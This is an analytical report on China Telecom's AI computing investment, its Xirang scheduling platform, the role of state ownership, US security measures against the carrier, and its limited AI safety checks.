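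Dividends compete with computing investment for China Telecom's cash. The company pays out 75% of its profit, and its dividend for 2025 was larger than its investment in computing. The state, which receives the largest share of the dividends, wants them as well as the investment, so Ke and his colleagues have to satisfy the same owner on both. SASAC has also said it will assess the stock-market performance of listed central enterprises, according to The Standard's *Outperforming SOEs to get bonus points*.

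China Telecom spent nearly half of its RMB 32.4 billion investment in the first half of 2026 on computing, almost double the amount a year earlier, according to broker research in 中财网's *中国电信智能业务加速增长 算力投入驱动长期价值* (2026). That is close to RMB 16 billion, slightly more than the interim dividend of RMB 14.7 billion.

On 16 November the company invited bids for 5,248 AI servers at a maximum of RMB 25.8 billion (财新网, *中国移动、中国电信相继启动大规模超节点集采*, 2026). This order could cost as much as the entire computing budget for 2026, although deliveries and payments will probably run into later years. In December Ke announced new gigawatt-scale data-centre campuses (财新网, *中国电信前10月智能服务收入超80亿元 将建设GW级算力园区*, 2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Given these plans, the spending restraint of March may not last.

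### Could profit explain the same choices?

Heavy investment in AI computing does not by itself show state direction. Alibaba, a private company, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least RMB 380 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is about RMB 127 billion a year, six times what China Telecom spent on computing in 2025. Ke also has commercial reasons to invest. He expects AI data centres to be the main source of future revenue and profit, according to AASTOCKS's *CHINA TELECOM Guides 9.2% Drop in Capex This Yr*. China Telecom reported that 94% of its AI computing capacity was in use in mid-2026.

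The other state carriers also shifted spending toward computing at the same time. China Unicom (2026) planned to put more than 35% of its capital expenditure into computing, and China Mobile was cutting its total by 9.5% while spending more on computing, according to Yicai Global's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*. The three carriers may have moved together because the state owns them all, or because they have all largely finished building their 5G networks and face slow growth in phone revenue.

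The location of China Telecom's data centres is also weak evidence of state influence. Alibaba has installed its new AI clusters in Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia and Zhongwei in Ningxia, both in western hub regions, so private companies see advantages there too. China Telecom has put its national storage centres in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou but keeps computing for running AI models close to customers in places such as Beijing and Jiangsu. A commercial operator would probably divide the work in a similar way. China Telecom's centre in Kunming, outside the eight hubs, is a less obvious commercial choice. It supports Yunnan province's ambition to be a digital hub for South and Southeast Asia, and China Telecom plans to invest billions of yuan more in the city. Without figures for the centre's profit, it is impossible to tell whether the business justifies the investment.

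China Telecom's choice of customers contributed to a 14.3% fall in operating cash flow in 2025, because clients of its digital services for industry and government were slow to pay. It still cut the payment notes it owed by 37%, citing its responsibility as a central enterprise, whereas a company interested only in profit might have delayed paying its own suppliers. However, new rules that year also pressed large private companies to pay small suppliers sooner. China Telecom's rural networks and disaster communications are even harder to justify by profit, but they belong mainly to the telecoms business and are weak evidence about the cloud.

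China Telecom's choice of chips is the clearest sign of state influence. Its June order for ordinary server processors, meant to cover two years, left out Intel and AMD, even though American export controls mostly don't restrict such processors. A profit-seeking company might well buy some Chinese processors to serve government customers, but Tianyi Cloud also rents servers to private businesses, which are free to use Intel and AMD. For AI servers, export controls are enough to explain the choice, because they restrict sales of the best foreign chips to private and state buyers alike.

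## What state control means for its role as a national compute provider

Chinese law has no category called a "national compute provider", so the phrase could mean a company that owns much of the country's computing power, one that schedules it for other owners, or one that the state prefers to buy from. China Telecom partly fits all three descriptions. It owns a large stock of AI chips, runs a platform that can send work to other owners' machines, and sells heavily to government, but it has competitors in all three roles.

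### Capacity it owns and capacity it can reach

Companies state their AI computing capacity in EFLOPS, or billion billion calculations per second. In its annual report for 2025, China Telecom reported 46 EFLOPS of its own capacity and 91 EFLOPS of capacity "owned and connected". By mid-2026 these figures had risen to 70.8 and 118.8, according to its interim results.

| EFLOPS | 2025 annual report | Mid-2026 | Increase |
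|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by China Telecom | 46 | 70.8 | 24.8 |
| Connected, owned by others (by subtraction) | 45 | 48 | 3 |
| Total | 91 | 118.8 | 27.8 |

Almost 90% of the increase in the total came from machines that China Telecom added itself. Other owners' capacity barely grew.

A connected data centre can receive jobs through China Telecom's platform, but its owner bought the chips, pays for the power and can normally decide what to sell and to whom. If a university needs its connected cluster for its own research, outside customers lose access, although the cluster may still count towards the total. An owner could also connect the same machines to a competitor's platform, and both companies might then count them. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell how much of the 48 EFLOPS China Telecom could use at short notice.

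Even the owned figure is hard to compare with anyone else's. Chips do more calculations per second with less precise numbers, typically twice as many at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and the annual report doesn't give the precision for China Telecom's totals. It does quote official data showing that the three big state carriers together have 94.4 EFLOPS of schedulable AI computing at 16-bit precision. China Telecom's 91 EFLOPS nearly equals that combined figure, so the two evidently count different things.

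The industry ministry wants China to have 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, according to China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026). China Telecom's own capacity is 0.7% of that. If both figures are measured at the same numerical precision, the company would need nearly 14 times its present capacity to supply a tenth of the national target.

The size of the largest available cluster also matters more than national totals to a developer training a large model, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results and usually have to be in one place. China Telecom reports four clusters of 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work.

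### How Xirang matches a job to a data centre

Xirang is China Telecom's platform for connecting and scheduling computing power. Version 2.0 supports more than 20 types of chip and uses 16 algorithms to schedule computing, networks and AI models together. The interim results do not explain how the algorithms work.

Suppose a developer wants 500 chips for three weeks to train a model. The connected sites report which chips they have and how many are free. The scheduler rules out sites with too little spare capacity and sites whose chips cannot run the developer's software. A program written for Nvidia's chips needs adapting before it runs on Huawei's. The scheduler then compares the remaining sites on price, waiting time and network connection. Training does not require instant responses, so a site in one of the western hubs may be the best choice. A Shanghai hospital that wants AI readings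 of scans within seconds would probably get a site nearby.

The developer's data also has to reach the chosen site. Sending 100 terabytes over a 10-gigabit line takes about 22 hours at full speed. China Telecom reports a delay of under 12 milliseconds between the eight national hubs, which helps applications that need quick responses but does little to speed up bulk transfers.

Once Xirang has a site, it runs the job in a container, a package that includes the software the job needs. BTW Media reports that the company aims to restart certain types of interrupted training from the last saved point within 15 minutes, and advises customers to test this themselves.

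Xirang does not make all of Tianyi Cloud's capacity interchangeable. According to BTW Media, customers cannot move an existing virtual machine even to another zone in the same region. Customers also depend on China Telecom's product decisions. On 3 February 2026, Tianyi Cloud told users of Yunxiao, an older AI computing service, that it would accept no new orders or renewals from 25 March and that they could stay only until 25 August.

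### Who decides which jobs go first

When capacity is short, whoever sets the scheduler's priorities decides which customers wait. This matters most for the computing pool that China Telecom leads for central state-owned enterprises. The annual report mentions the pool but does not list its members, give its size or explain how it would ration capacity. The pool could be reserved machines or little more than a shared catalogue. SASAC supervises the enterprises in the pool, so it could settle a dispute between them or ask China Telecom to put a particular project first.

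In September 2026 China Telecom formed a consortium with two other central state-owned enterprises, the grid operator China Southern Power Grid and the electricity generator State Power Investment Corporation. They want to move flexible computing jobs to wherever wind and solar power is plentiful, according to Yicai Global's *China Southern Power Allies With China Telecom, State Power Investment* (2026). The grid company will provide scheduling support and energy data, State Power Investment will provide renewable power, and China Telecom will provide its scheduling platform and fibre network. By June 2027 the partners aim to finish setting up the consortium and to have better links between electricity and computing in parts of Guangdong and Guizhou.

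The consortium is part of the industry ministry's plan for a national system of linked computing hubs, so the ministry can influence the consortium's technical rules. SASAC could also intervene, as it could with the pool. Yicai Global doesn't name a lead partner or describe any rule for whose jobs run first. The grid company may have the most practical influence over when jobs run, because the partners need its data to send jobs where renewable power is available.

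No published rule for the pool or the consortium appears to let the state reserve capacity or withhold it from a customer, but general law gives the state emergency powers. Under the Telecommunications Regulations, the industry ministry can commandeer telecoms facilities in a major disaster or similar emergency with the State Council's approval. Once the state has ordered a national defence mobilisation, governments can requisition civilian facilities and equipment. Neither power is limited to state companies. In ordinary times the state has an easier option with China Telecom, because SASAC can assign it a task.

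### A favoured supplier with competitors

Tianyi Cloud has to compete even for state customers, despite its national cloud label. China Telecom's annual report cites IDC figures that rank the company second in China's market for public-cloud infrastructure (rented servers, storage and networking) in the third quarter of 2025. The ranking leaves out private clouds, which many government bodies use, so it is an imperfect guide to China Telecom's position among state customers.

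China Telecom competes with China Mobile and China Unicom for many of the same customers, and local governments have favoured their own platforms. *China's Local State Cloud Platforms to Have Limited Market Impact* (Lai and Li, 2021) describes a document, circulated online in August 2021, that required companies owned by the city of Tianjin to move to a cloud under the city's state-asset regulator. Companies on outside public clouds had two months after their leases ended to transfer all their data, with a general deadline of September 2022. The paper counts China Telecom among the outside suppliers, along with Alibaba and Tencent. A preference for state ownership can therefore work against China Telecom when a city wants to use its own company.

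The effect was probably smaller than the document implied. Industry insiders told Lai and Li that the local platforms lacked technical skills and would have to hire existing cloud companies to build and run them. An analyst also expected large central enterprises to avoid clouds run by local governments, which leaves an opening for a central enterprise such as China Telecom.

Private customers can go to Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent, although moving becomes harder once they have built systems on one cloud. Tianyi Cloud's storage supports a widely used standard, but BTW Media found that Tianyi's migration service copies only the latest version of each file by default.

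### Wider access or idle machines?

China Telecom reported a 94% utilization rate for its AI computing in mid-2026 but did not explain how it measured the rate. It could be the share of chips that customers have rented or the share of time that the chips spend working. If customers rent 94 of every 100 chips and use them half the time, the first measure gives 94% and the second 47%. The interim results list the rate beside China Telecom's own capacity, so it probably excludes machines owned by others.

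There is also little evidence on returns. Revenue from AI computing rose 95% in the first half of 2026, while revenue from data centres rose 9.3%. The interim results do not give the amount of revenue or profit from AI computing. China Telecom's net profit fell 15% to RMB 19.6 billion, though the company reports growth after adjusting for a change in value-added tax. Minority shareholders across its subsidiaries, including the cloud company's outside investors, bore a loss of RMB 103 million, after a profit of RMB 2 million a year earlier. That total covers several businesses, not only the cloud company.

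The best argument for state backing is that it puts computing in places where a private company might not. China Telecom has storage sites in all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China and is developing local AI cloud platforms in 30 cities. A small firm that cannot afford its own cluster can rent capacity through Xirang, or use any of 142 AI models through China Telecom's TokenHub service. Scheduling can also match customers with machines that would otherwise stand idle.

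Critics can argue that state backing helps create idle computing capacity. Three central carriers and many local governments have reasons to build capacity, and each wants its own platform. The ministry's plan for 2030 calls for better matching of computing supply and demand, which suggests that officials already see a problem. China Telecom itself had overlapping platforms and has merged two of them, Yunxiao and Huiju, into Xirang.

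If the 94% measures real work, China Telecom's own AI chips are not idle. But the figure doesn't cover its ordinary servers or the rest of the country's computing capacity. Capacity that other owners connect to Xirang may be less busy, because owners with plenty of customers have little reason to look for more there. Usage figures for each province would show whether the sites that serve poorer regions attract enough work, but the interim results give only a national rate.

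### The foreign security argument

American officials argue that the state controls China Telecom, that Chinese law obliges it to help the authorities, and that it has technical access to other people's data that someone could use to do harm. Most of their evidence concerns China Telecom's American subsidiary, not Tianyi Cloud. BTW Media warns against treating the two companies as one, because other parts of China Telecom sell cloud services abroad.

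State ownership is not in dispute. *Stranger Pings* (2026), a bipartisan investigation by the House Select Committee on China, found that the American subsidiaries of China's three big carriers are not truly independent of their parent companies.

The legal premise rests mainly on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request such help. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crime, subject to "strict approval procedures".

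A Chinese company has no independent court in which it could realistically resist a request under the intelligence law, and the duty of secrecy means that outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one. This weakens the safeguards that the law's defenders stress: the words "in accordance with the law" and Article 8, which tells the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests. The law's duties on companies apply to Alibaba as much as to China Telecom, but state ownership removes a possible source of resistance because the state also chooses the managers who would have to refuse.

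What an operator can technically access depends on the service it runs. The committee found that China Telecom's American subsidiary had ten active points of presence, where its network meets others, and that about a quarter of its US transmission hardware came from Huawei, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup*. An operator at such a site may be able to watch or divert traffic. Encryption hides the content of messages but usually not who is communicating with whom. A cloud provider can have deeper access because it runs the machines that process customers' data. Customers can encrypt stored files with keys that only they hold, but most software has to decrypt data before working on it.

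BusinessWorld reported that American regulators and lawmakers fear the carriers could pass personal information and trade secrets from their clouds to the Chinese government, or lock American customers out of their own data. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) similarly warned in a letter to China Telecom of possible espionage or sabotage through the company's internet and cloud operations.

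### Past conduct and inferences from ownership

There is evidence that internet traffic has been wrongly diverted through China Telecom's network. For about 18 minutes in April 2010, China Telecom passed on false routes that affected around 15% of the internet's destinations, including American government networks. The US Justice and Defense departments say it has misrouted American traffic at least six times. However, routing errors are common, and the diversions alone do not prove intent.

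The committee's own count is much larger, at 108,891 cases between January 2018 and May 2025 in which networks linked to mainland China or Hong Kong announced American internet addresses without permission. But that total covers many networks besides China Telecom's, and the committee accepts that some cases may have been mistakes.

The committee also looked for links to Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telecoms companies that US agencies attribute to Chinese state-linked actors. Its most detailed evidence concerns China Mobile, whose network appeared at least 192 times on active routes to the hackers' servers. It also found that, shortly before the campaign became public, the routing activity of China Telecom's American subsidiary rose and fell together with that of Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company under US sanctions. Neither pattern proves that a carrier helped the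 hackers, and the committee did not allege that the carriers' employees knew of the campaign or took part.

The claim that Tianyi Cloud would hand over a foreign customer's data is therefore inferred from ownership, law and technical access. The committee's published findings include no case in which it did so. Governments may reasonably act on such a risk before harm occurs, but they would be judging what China Telecom could do, and the routing incidents are only indirect evidence of that.

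China Telecom has said little in public. The three carriers did not respond to press questions about the report, and they gave the committee documents only after it issued subpoenas. China Telecom's American subsidiary told the committee that it had had no routing incidents since joining an industry scheme for routing security, but public records are too sparse to confirm this. According to ComplexDiscovery, Li Yan, of a state-run research institute in Beijing, objected that the report showed no causal link between the carriers' connections and the hacking.

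### What the United States has done

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, revoked the American subsidiary's authorisation to provide telecoms services in 2021. The subsidiary challenged the decision in court and lost. The order did not cover cloud services or require the company to remove equipment from data centres. Later proposals are meant to close that gap.

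| Date | Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | FCC revokes authorisation for telecoms services | In force |
| 30 April 2026 | FCC proposes a ban on connecting with listed carriers, including at their data centres | Proposal, no final ban |
| 4 August 2026 | House committee recommends new powers over remaining Chinese equipment | Recommendation to Congress |
| 19 November 2026 | FCC bars direct access to US phone numbers | Approved |
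| 2026 | Digital Infrastructure Act would ban high-risk carriers from US data centres and cloud services | Bill, unlikely to pass before January |

The April proposal matters most for network access. *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the proposal would stop American carriers from connecting with the listed companies. It could also prevent China Telecom from running data centres in the United States, according to TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech*. Public comments closed on 8 June, according to *United States* (2026) by CAICT, a Chinese government institute. Qi's *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (2026) reports that China Unicom's American subsidiary objected that a ban would fracture part of the global network and harm American companies with business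 in China.

November's order has less to do with the cloud. Mack (2026) reported in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* that it covers China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. The FCC presented it partly as a measure against illegal automated calls. China's commerce ministry called the decision "malicious" and said it had no factual basis, according to *China slams US ban on telecom companies* (2026).

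The Digital Infrastructure Act would apply directly to businesses like Tianyi Cloud's. It would fine offenders US$1 million a day and extend the penalties to their affiliates and American partners, according to *Banned Chinese Telecoms Still Hold Data Center Footholds, Prompting $1M-A-Day Penalty Bill* (Scott, 2026). The bill's sponsor expects to continue with it in the next Congress.

### AI safety and outside checks

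The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and most of the work China Telecom reports under that term concerns security. In 2025 it published a white paper on governing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and released open-source safeguards for large AI models. In 2026 it reported a platform for evaluating AI security, a system for monitoring agents and a store of approved agent skills. It says the protections on its own office agent are over 97% accurate, but does not say what it tested.

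China's industry ministry and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, both selected the evaluation platform as a model case. These selections recognise the project but are not audits of the company's models. China's rules also require generative AI services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. This check comes from outside the company, but the state that imposes it also owns China Telecom.

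The interim results mention no independent body that tests China Telecom's models or agents for dangerous behaviour. They also mention no safety checks on the models that customers train with rented computing power, even though a large compute provider may enable far more AI development than it carries out itself.
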